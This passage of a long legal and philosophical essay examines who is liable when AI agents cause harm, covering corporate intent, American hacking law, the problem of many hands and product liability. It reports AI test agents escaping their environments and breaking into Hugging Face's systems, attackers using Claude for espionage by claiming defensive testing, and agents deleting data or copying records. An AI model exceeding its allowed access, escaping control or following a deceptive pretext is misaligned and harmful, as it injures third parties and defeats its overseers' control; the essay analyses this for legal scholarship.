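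The period over which the court considered the programmer's knowledge transfers better to AI agents. If what the programmer knew up to the moment of the trade matters, then what a company learns between setting up an agent and the harm should matter too. For example, a hospital that sets up a billing agent in January and receives complaints about false invoices in March can't defend its June invoices by relying on what it believed in January.

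### An unwitting means

Criminal law also treats someone who commits a crime through a child, or through an adult who doesn't know the facts, as if they had committed it personally. Lawyers call the intermediary an "innocent agent", although that person is usually not an agent under agency law.

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder even though she had not foreseen how the poison would reach the baby.

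In the espionage campaign run through Claude, the attackers wanted the break-ins and told Claude that it was doing defensive tests, so they are guilty even if Claude chose steps they hadn't thought of. American federal law would cover them without anyone having to decide what Claude is, because it punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime "if directly performed by him or another". A hospital administrator who gave an AI agent false treatment records so that it would overcharge would be guilty for the same reason.

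This doesn't help against an honest hospital, or against OpenAI on the published facts. The mother in *Michael* already had a guilty mind and needed someone else to carry out the act. The hospital's AI agent carries out the act, but no one behind it has a guilty mind.

### Proposals to close the gap

Diamantis proposes that jurors judge a company as they would a person. They would look at everything the company did and ask which state of mind best explains it, without first looking for a guilty employee. The proposal draws on psychological research in which people used the same mental processes to judge groups and individuals. At the hospital, jurors could consider the pressure to raise receipts, the lack of an audit and the months of unexplained growth, and conclude that the hospital knew. An AI agent would cause no special difficulty, because the jury would not need to find a human who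 knew everything.

Psychological research shows that jurors could attribute intent to a company, but not that they would do so accurately. A company may appear to have had a plan even if its departments never talk to each other. A human defendant can tell the jury that the apparent plan was a coincidence, while a company can only call witnesses who each saw part of what happened.

Diamantis has since applied this thinking to software. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) borrows the philosophical idea that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's mind, and argues that an algorithm can similarly be part of a company's mind. The hospital would then know what its AI agent had registered about the patients' real treatment. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) proposes treating an algorithm's harmful act as a company's own when the company controls the algorithm and seeks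 to benefit from it. The hospital clearly benefits from its AI agent, but it shares control with the companies that built the software.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for gathering evidence. An investigator examines three features of an AI system and treats each as a stand-in for something the law normally looks for in a person:

| Feature of the system | Stands in for | At the hospital |
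|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The AI agent kept choosing codes that raised receipts |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | It calculated how much more the government would pay |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | Nothing compared the codes with the treatment records |

The investigator then draws a graph of how the developer, deployer, user and software influenced each other, and uses it to divide culpability among the humans and companies. Mukherjee and Chang do not want software to become a legal person. They compare their approach to Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could trade with a fund their master let them manage. If the master had ordered the deal, he owed the whole debt. Otherwise, he owed only up to the value of the fund.

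The Roman rule suggests a sensible way to scale liability to what a party authorised, but it dealt with commercial debts, which don't require a guilty mind. The harm in the third row of the table can easily be traced to a person, because someone decided to do without a check. In the first row, the hospital set the goal of higher receipts, but the AI agent came up with the false codes itself, so tracing can't show that a human wanted them. Tracing seems better suited to proving negligence or recklessness than intent.

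Legislatures could also require a less culpable mental state. Mondaq suggests that negligence or gross negligence might be enough for some crimes. The railroad's objection from 1909, that this punishes people who did nothing wrong, would then apply again. The objection has constitutional force for individuals. Mondaq cites American rulings that due process generally prohibits imprisoning someone who isn't personally blameworthy. Companies can't go to prison, but a conviction still condemns them and harms their shareholders and staff. Diamantis argues for keeping a guilty-mind requirement for companies because criminal law can't serve its purposes without one.

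The complaint about fault is strongest against any rule that would convict a company solely because of what its software aimed to do, since the company might have taken every reasonable precaution. The complaint is much weaker when the company's staff saw warnings and carried on.

### The 2026 break-ins under American hacking law

The law professor Paul Ohm suggested the reverse of the hospital comparison at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. He told senators to take the published reports on the Hugging Face attack and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

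Whether the company has a guilty mind depends largely on whether someone's intent can be imputed to it. If employees had broken in, their intent would count as the company's, but nobody has shown that any employee wanted the break-in.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, mostly punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Johnson reports that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. One of the Act's offences covers damage caused recklessly, but the access that led to the damage must still be intentional.

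The table applies the rules for companies to OpenAI. Of these rules, only borrowed intent and, in some courts, collective knowledge are part of American law, so the other rows show how courts in a different legal system might treat the same facts.

| Rule | What a prosecutor could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's intent | Staff ran hacking tests with the usual filters off and restarted them on 7 July | Anyone who meant the agents to enter another company's systems |
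| Directing mind or senior manager | Leaders responsible for incident response were in post during the warnings | Evidence that any of them understood the danger |
| Collective knowledge | Different staff saw agents reach the internet in May, misuse the package service in June and take control of it by 5 July | Intent, which cannot be added up |
| Corporate culture | California's allegation that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety | Proof of the allegation |
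| The company's systems | OpenAI trained one model for persistence and resumed tests after earlier escapes | A design aimed at real targets, since the tests used practice ones |

Collective knowledge comes closest to showing a guilty mind, because the warnings together suggest that OpenAI knew its test agents could get out and misuse systems that were off limits. But responders had shut down the package service and put fixes in place before the restart. If they believed the fixes would work, the company looks more careless than reckless. Anthropic has a stronger defense, because neither it nor its testing partner knew the internet connection was open.

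Lawyers who have worked on such cases mostly doubt that a prosecution would succeed. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks, and that even if an AI agent acted intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

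Ryan Calo also thinks a criminal case would probably fail. eNCA quotes him as saying that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, that describes knowledge, which is a higher bar than recklessness.

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, is more open to prosecuting a company. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one. If he meant the CFAA, prosecutors would still need to prove intentional access.

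At a congressional hearing in September, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, described a much narrower target, saying the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would exclude every test described here, but his statement is about priorities and does not bind prosecutors. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

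### When surprise becomes knowledge

OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", but Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first organisation to have such an incident could say it didn't know this could happen. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju argues, another is at least "knowing".

Older cases support part of this argument. They show that warnings can establish awareness of a risk, though juries don't always find it. Just Security describes *People v. Knoller*, in which a Californian kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. She admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them, but still walked them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of murder. By contrast, an Indiana jury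 acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, although prosecutors argued that executives knew about the car's design flaw.

Both were cases about deaths, and in neither did the prosecution have to prove that the defendant intended anyone to die. A hacking charge is different. Knowing that test agents sometimes break into other systems falls short of knowing that today's test will, and the gap matters more than Kajunju allows. Suppose each test run has a 0.3 percent chance of ending in a break-in, independently of the others. Then the chance of at least one break-in in 1,000 runs is

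1 − 0.997<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.95

A laboratory that knows these figures is nearly certain that its testing programme will lead to a break-in, but can reasonably expect any one run to be harmless. Whether it acts "knowingly" depends on whether a court considers a single run or the whole programme. Courts have usually been reluctant to infer criminal knowledge from such statistics, since anyone who builds enough bridges can predict that a worker will eventually die.

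Even if a court accepted the whole programme as the relevant conduct, a company that knew break-ins would happen would not necessarily have intended them. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in one of the CFAA's main access offences to exclude people who accessed a computer by accident. Kajunju concedes that applying the statute to AI agents could be complicated.

A company must also have noticed the earlier incidents. Anthropic discovered its own only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not have learned from them at the time. It knows about them now, and by the autumn of 2026 every large AI laboratory had read about several such incidents. The next company whose test agents break into a stranger's systems will find it hard to deny that it knew of the risk. That makes recklessness much easier to prove, although recklessness about access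 is still not enough under the current CFAA.

### Charges, lawsuits and Congress

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that no criminal charge had followed by 13 October 2026. None appears to have followed by early December either. The FBI had not announced any investigation when Tucker reported in late September.

Two civil lawsuits raise the same questions about OpenAI's state of mind. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which also allows civil claims. It alleges that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to access them (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

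The words "caused to be accessed" help the nonprofit, because OpenAI started the agents. The nonprofit also relies on California Civil Code section 1714.46, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. But that section only removes a defense, so the nonprofit must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Its best evidence is probably the series of warnings before the restart. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes an allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control.

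California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. An Australian prosecutor might make the same argument to prove a guilty mind, but Bonta doesn't need to prove one because he is suing over unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He wants an injunction, restitution and penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, and OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

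Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference would be decisive in a criminal court, because ignoring a sign usually means having noticed it, while missing one may be only negligence. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas YAC News says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases. Those incidents help prove what OpenAI knew in July only if they happened before the attack and someone had noticed them by then.

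Congress has held hearings but appears to have made no finding about the incidents. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its continued testing reckless (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). At the 30 September hearing, Ohm acknowledged that hacking laws could be hard to use because their intent requirements were written for humans (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

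Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its two main rules. Operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their AI agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their AI agent was capable of hacking.

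The rule for developers would fit the Hugging Face case closely. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it plainly knew that they could, and the dispute would be about whether its precautions were reasonable. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and the bill would attach criminal penalties to it, which Murphy has said could include prison for executives. The objection about fault is most serious here, because a court would have to decide whether an executive who overlooked a warning is blameworthy enough to be imprisoned.

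## Is anyone responsible when many hands contributed?

Before a court could imprison an executive over a hacking test, it would have to separate that executive's fault from the faults of engineers, other managers and outside firms. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the same difficulty in government and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the results.

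This problem can arise with only four companies. Suppose a bank (the user) wants to know whether an AI agent could break into its payment system. It hires a software company (the deployer), whose hacking agent runs on a model from a laboratory (the developer), and a testing firm (an evaluation partner), which builds a copy of the payment system for the agent to attack. The testing firm expects the software company to block the agent's internet access, while the software company expects the copy to have no internet connection. Each has a document that supports its expectation, so nobody blocks the agent's internet access. When the agent can't find its target, it breaks into a real company with a similar name and copies its customer records.

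One phone call between the two firms would have prevented this, but neither had a reason to make it. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem by cases like this one, where we can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. Their definition requires a group that can bear responsibility, and four companies with separate owners are not obviously such a group. But Van de Poel and colleagues allow for loose groups that share no aim, provided we could reasonably expect the members to organise to prevent a harm. The bank and its two contractors probably form such a group, but the laboratory, which has never heard of the test, probably isn't part of it.

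If they are right, an incident record with a single field for the responsible party can't be filled in correctly for the bank's test. Naming the testing firm would blame a company that acted reasonably, and the group that failed has no name to enter.

### The hands behind the software

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computing was eroding accountability, partly because many hands contribute to each system. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes four levels at which she found the problem. Companies produce most software, and no one person in a company makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate parts and add components from outside. The finished program relies on other programs, which may be faulty. When software runs a machine, a harm may come from the code, the hardware or the connection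 between them.

Machine learning adds more contributors, because many products start from a model that many people at another company helped to train. The laboratory in the bank example counts as one party, but one group of its staff may have chosen the training data while another decided the model was ready for release.

Cooper and colleagues consider tracing a harm back through all these contributors a technical challenge that people can meet. Better tracing would help when nobody knows who did what. It would help the bank less, because complete logs would show what each firm did and why it had seemed reasonable.

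### Excuses, and what remains after them

Thompson thinks investigators give up on individuals too early. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies two standard conditions. A person's act or omission must have helped to cause the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often claim that they fail one of these conditions, and he accepts fewer of their excuses than most people would:

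- "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one official, it also excuses whoever would have stepped in, and so on until no one is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.
- "I didn't know." An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.
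- "I had no choice." This usually means that every option was unpleasant, as for Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses.

OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop a test run. They might say they never imagined an attack on Hugging Face. Thompson would ask whether they should have expected agents already misusing the package service to go further. The answer depends on what the staff could see and what their job was.

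Even after investigators have identified everyone at fault, the harm may far exceed their combined faults. In such cases, Thompson looks at the organisation's design and asks who had the knowledge and power to change it. He also wants to put someone in charge of the structure from then on, though he admits the irony that this adds more hands. The bank could appoint a person to confirm that every test environment is closed. If that person skips the check next time, it will be clear who is to blame.

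It also needs an overseer who is both independent and well informed, and these qualities tend to conflict. METR's investigators were independent of OpenAI but relied on it for access.

Investigators may have reasons not to name individuals. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individuals, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands this choice but thinks it made the report less useful to later decision makers. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face break-in has the same weakness, since it names two companies but no one inside them. Its editors could hardly have done more with what OpenAI published.

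### Four ways to choose who answers

A court, a regulator or a journalist still has to decide whom to question. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes four strategies for dealing with a large public organisation. He defines being accountable as having to explain one's conduct to someone who can ask questions and pass judgment, and possibly facing consequences.

| Strategy | Who answers | In the bank's test |
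|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The organisation as a whole | Each company, without anyone having to find the engineer who relied on the wrong document |
| Hierarchical, or "one for all" | The person at the top, who can then question subordinates | Four chief executives, with nobody above them |
| Collective, or "all for one" | Any member, for everything | Anyone who works for any of the companies, including a cashier at the bank |
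| Individual, or "each for himself" | Each person, in proportion to their contribution | The engineers who set up the test, the manager who hired both firms, and perhaps the people who trained the model |

The collective strategy is quick but usually unfair. Bovens gives the example of fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, where it matters whether someone ordered the secret accounts or merely processed data. He thinks the strategy suits only small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet.

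The hierarchical strategy depends on a chain of command, but AI agents often come from several companies with no such chain between them. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019) raises this problem for self-driving cars, whose parts and software come from groups of firms with no clear hierarchy. The bank ordered the test and so could be treated as the top of the chain, but it knew the least about the network. The companies would do better to agree in advance which of them leads, as Thompson's approach would suggest.

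Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest way to judge people because it depends on what they did rather than on their rank. In an earlier book, *The Quest for Responsibility*, he calls it the most promising of the four models, provided that individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. An engineer who sees an open connection but has no power to stop the test doesn't have that chance.

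In the bank's test, perhaps nobody is at fault under the individual strategy, but under the corporate strategy four companies must at least explain themselves. An editor whose record has room for only one organisation applies the corporate strategy but stops after the first company. This matters little if the whole failure happened inside that company, as much of it seems to have done at OpenAI. For the bank's test, the entry would depend on which of the four companies the editor thought of first.

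### A panel that approves what most of it opposes

Treating a company as a single party assumes that we can say what the company thought. Suppose the bank has three reviewers who must clear every test, and a test may start only if the task is authorised and the environment is isolated. One reviewer thinks both conditions hold. Another has seen odd network traffic and doubts that the environment is isolated. The third thinks the bank still needs a supplier's permission.

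| | Is the task authorised? | Is the environment isolated? | Should the test start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

The test starts if the panel votes on each condition and then applies the rule, but not if it votes directly on whether to start, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgments will always give complete and consistent answers if it lets each member hold any consistent set of opinions, counts every member equally and treats every question in the same way.

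An investigator therefore can't work out the bank's judgment by interviewing the reviewers and taking the majority view. Under its procedure, the bank judged that the test should start, although two of its three reviewers thought it shouldn't. Separate judgments can produce a decision that most of the people who made them would have rejected, whereas courts that combine employees' knowledge assume that separate facts add up to a fuller picture.

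Pettit has used cases like this to argue that a group can have judgments of its own and be responsible for acting on them. The example alone doesn't establish that, because a spreadsheet could combine the three votes in the same way and we wouldn't hold it responsible. But the example does show that the outcome depends on the voting procedure as well as the votes, so whoever chose the procedure also contributed.

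The reviewers are responsible too, because the test would not have started if B had voted "no" on authorisation or C had voted "no" on isolation. If the votes were open, B also saw the panel approve a test that B believed was unsafe, and could have objected. If the ballots were secret, B might reasonably have expected the panel to refuse, and the case is closer to one in which only the group is responsible.

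### Does AI add a gap of its own?

The bank's loss could have happened without AI, since two firms can just as easily misunderstand each other about who locks a door. Some philosophers think AI creates a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing as computer systems become more complex and people can control them less directly. In such a gap, it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm, but no one had the control or foresight that responsibility requires.

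This problem is distinct, at least in principle, from the problem of many hands. Suppose an engineer working alone trains a model, turns it into an AI agent and runs it with every known precaution. The agent then harms a stranger in a way that nobody had thought possible. No one seems responsible, and the number of contributors can't explain why, because only one person was involved.

Real cases usually involve both. The engineer would almost certainly start from someone else's model, as the operator of the Matplotlib agent did, and people at the company that trained it might already know about the behaviour that surprised the engineer. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that responsibility gaps come from fragmented institutions rather than from uncertainty about whether machines are agents. The evidence from OpenAI mostly supports this, because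 different staff saw different warnings before the attack. Much of the foresight that Matthias would look for existed, but perhaps no single person had all of it.

*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gap always reduces to an older problem, and that our view of AI's agency determines which one. If we keep looking for responsible individuals, the gap is an instance of the problem of many hands. Otherwise, we accept that a collective can be responsible. The case of the lone engineer is awkward for this argument, because only one human is involved and it seems odd to call one person and a program a collective. Llorca Albareda could reply that nobody builds an AI agent alone, which is true today, but only because of how the industry currently works.

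The philosopher Peter Königs treats the two problems as distinct and doubts that responsibility gaps matter much. The lone engineer's case partly supports that doubt. If she took every precaution and nobody could have foreseen the harm, the harm resembles a lightning strike, and we don't normally complain that no one is to blame for lightning. The stranger may need money, but we can arrange compensation without blaming anyone.

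The comparison fails once someone could have foreseen the harm, as is now the case when test agents escape. A database that allows for responsibility gaps would also need a way to record that no one was responsible. If the editor leaves the field empty, a reader can't tell whether no one was found responsible or no one has investigated.

### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that harms from AI leave an abundance of responsible people. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but we would think him callous if he dismissed the accident as nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is morally *answerable*. He owes the child's parents an account of what he did and an acknowledgement of his part in it. More generally, people are answerable for a harm if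 they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they met that obligation.

Other theorists of answerability disagree, because they think we answer only for things that reflect our judgment, and the accident reflects nothing about the driver's. Kiener replies with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on doesn't disappear. Parents who can't take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver, the next best thing to not hitting the child is to explain himself to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as a proof. Ordinary decency doesn't seem enough to explain why the driver owes the family this, since it wouldn't oblige a passer-by to justify how he had been driving.

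Kiener then adds more people. Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's error and the tyres' poor grip coincide. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the crash, although one may have a stronger obligation to explain than the other.

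If either contribution would have been enough by itself, Carol and Dan would both be *fully* responsible, though neither would be *solely* responsible. A person's responsibility does not shrink because others also contributed, although Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" can fall when other people contribute to the same harm.

Kiener's categories leave out one common arrangement. In his cases of overdetermination, each contribution is sufficient alone, and in his cases of joint causation, each is necessary. At the boiler firm, any two of the three approvals were enough, so no single approval was either sufficient or necessary. He could include all three people by using the NESS test.

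Kiener's account is most useful to the company whose records the bank's AI agent copied. Both contractors helped cause the break-in and had an obligation to keep the test closed, so both owe that company an explanation. The bank and the laboratory probably do too. But if all four explain themselves and each turns out to have acted reasonably, the company will know much more and still have nobody to blame. Kiener defines responsibility as answerability, whereas people who worry about responsibility gaps are often thinking of blame, so the same case can have many parties who are answerable and none who are blameworthy.

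An abundance of responsibility also creates a practical problem. *Diffused responsibility* (2022), a paper on AI tools that advise doctors, warns of a bystander effect, in which people do nothing because responsibility is spread among many. Four companies that each owe an explanation may all wait for the others to go first. An incident record that named only the testing firm would make this worse. The entry would be correct in Kiener's terms, but readers would take "responsible" to mean "solely responsible", so the other three companies could use it to excuse themselves.

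### Four meanings of "responsible"

Some of these disagreements arise because "responsibility" has more than one meaning. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table applies them to two of the parties in the bank's test.

| Sense | What it means | The AI agent | The testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
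| Causal | It was a cause, though perhaps not the main one | Yes | Yes |
| Role | It had tasks or duties | A task, but no duties | A duty to build a safe test environment |
| Legal liability | The law can punish it or make it pay | No | Only if it breached a duty of care |
| Moral | It acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the result | No | Doubtful, because it had reason to think the other firm had blocked access |

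A party that meets the moral conditions deserves blame only if it also fell short of a duty or of the care we expect. Nobody is morally responsible for an outcome they did not help cause, but many people help cause outcomes without being liable or to blame for them. An entry that lists "AI" as the cause of the break-in can therefore be true without excusing anyone.

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems can't choose to act differently. Varied behavior isn't enough to show choice, since dice also land differently each time and we don't think they choose. The same reply applies to critics who might point out that Anthropic's research model stopped its attack once but usually carried on in re-runs.

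Their argument is weaker where they claim that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can disappear. They don't show that it can't. By their own conditions, someone is responsible only if they had control and could foresee the harm, and there may be no one in a long chain who met both conditions. Their framework is better as a list of questions to ask about each party than as an argument against responsibility gaps.

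The case also shows why a "responsible entity" field is hard for editors to fill in consistently, even when they agree on every fact. One editor might enter the AI agent, meaning that it carried out the break-in. Another might enter the testing firm, meaning that the firm was supposed to prevent it.

### Blaming whoever stands nearest

The last human who could have stepped in often takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for an automated system's accident and protect the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. Her main evidence is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both focused on errors by the operators or pilots and paid less attention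 to the automated systems they had to work with. These cases can show how blame shifts in this way, but two accidents are too few to show how often it happens.

Porter and colleagues discuss a later case, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who had been negligent, pleaded guilty to endangerment. It was unfair that she alone bore criminal liability, because well-documented engineering failures at the company had also contributed to the death.

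Porter and colleagues suggest ways to check whether a role is fair to the person who holds it. The role should be clear and suited to its setting, the person should be able to carry it out, and it shouldn't conflict with their other duties. The role of approving an AI agent's actions can easily fail these checks. Suppose the boiler firm's CRM had asked the office manager to approve 1,140 deletions with one click. Her job would have been to catch the mistake, but she might not have had the time or information to do it. The log would still record that she approved every deletion.

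In 1996, Nissenbaum warned of the opposite danger, that people use the computer as a scapegoat and, once they have blamed it, tend to underestimate what humans did. She compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. An AI agent has more influence over what happens than a bullet does, so it makes a more convincing scapegoat.

Whether the human or the software gets the blame may depend on how visible the human is. The safety driver was in the car, but no one was beside the agents that entered Hugging Face, and the Guardian's headline was about an AI agent that "went rogue". In both cases, attention stays on the end of the delegation chain nearest the harm, and an editor who has to pick one name from the news coverage is likely to pick that one. For PocketOS, the headlines focus on the AI agent, while critics on social media blame the company that used it. An entry naming either one would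 leave out Railway, the cloud host.

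## Can liability be assigned without finding intent?

In much of civil law, courts decide who must pay by looking at how people behaved or what they sold, without asking about motives. The customer whose boiler went uninspected has the same medical bills whether the office manager was malicious, careless or unlucky. Some scholars think courts should take the same approach to harm done through AI agents.

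### Risky agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), give the fullest statement of this view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Their premise is that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by handing a job to software, so they propose that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

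They also ask why the law ever requires proof of a state of mind, and their main answer is that the requirement protects liberty. An American politician who sues a newspaper for libel must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because reporters who feared lawsuits over honest mistakes would publish less. This reason doesn't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits.

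The threat of liability can't deter software from speaking, but it might lead the company behind it to block every question about a politician's record. Under Ayres and Balkin's proposal, a politician could win against a chatbot's developer by proving carelessness, but would lose against an equally careless newspaper. Ayres and Balkin reply that the interests of listeners have never protected a speaker who acts with malice. But this doesn't justify holding a developer liable for carelessness alone when a newspaper would not be.

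Ayres and Balkin propose two ways for courts to assign liability without finding intent. One is to impose a duty of reasonable care on everyone who designs, trains, runs or uses an AI program. Designers would have to choose training data carefully, test for risks and install filters, and warning users would not excuse a careless design. If one company trains a model, another adjusts it and a third hosts it, each company's duty would depend on its role.

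The other tool is to ascribe intent. A court would presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would hold the person or company behind the program responsible for them. Human users would still be judged by their own intent, so someone who writes a prompt in order to produce libel acts with malice regardless of what the court presumes about the program.

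The second tool has weaker support. Ayres and Balkin cite a comment in an earlier *Restatement* on torts, but it covers only consequences that a person knows are certain or substantially certain, and "foreseeable" covers far more. A manager could foresee that a clean-up might delete some live customers, so the presumption would treat the boiler firm's accident as deliberate destruction. In a shorter version of the essay, Ayres and Balkin add the words "given the state of their knowledge", but then the court would again have to ask what the AI agent knew, which the duty of care avoids.

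### Four rules compared

Negligence, which enforces the duty of care, is one of four rules that might make someone liable without a finding about the software's intent.

| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | The care was reasonable |
| Product defect, under EU law | A defect in the product caused the injury, although courts can presume part of this | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
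| Strict liability for AI agents, under a Rhode Island bill | The AI agent did something that would be a tort or crime if a person did it, and no user or intermediary was at fault | The AI agent met the standard of care for a human doing the same job |
| Failure to prevent fraud, under UK law | Someone working for a large organisation committed fraud to benefit it | The organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud |

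Under negligence, the sick customer needs to show that someone was careless. If a reasonable office manager would have checked the list before the software deleted 1,140 contacts, the boiler firm pays, because an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work. The CRM company may also have to pay if a careful company would have required confirmation for such a large deletion. The laboratory is harder to hold liable, because the customer would have to identify a precaution in training that would have prevented the error. If all three took reasonable care, the customer bears the loss.

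In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

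Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends the negligence standard but would make negligence easier to prove. If a model acted much as a criminal would, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people can legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. The customer could use the deletion itself as evidence of carelessness, though a jury might still decide the laboratory had been careful enough.

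### Software as a defective product

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, how other connected products may affect it, and whether it can keep learning after its release. The manufacturer's intentions are irrelevant. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain situations:

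- **The defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- **The causal link**, if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what remains unproven is likely.

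The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

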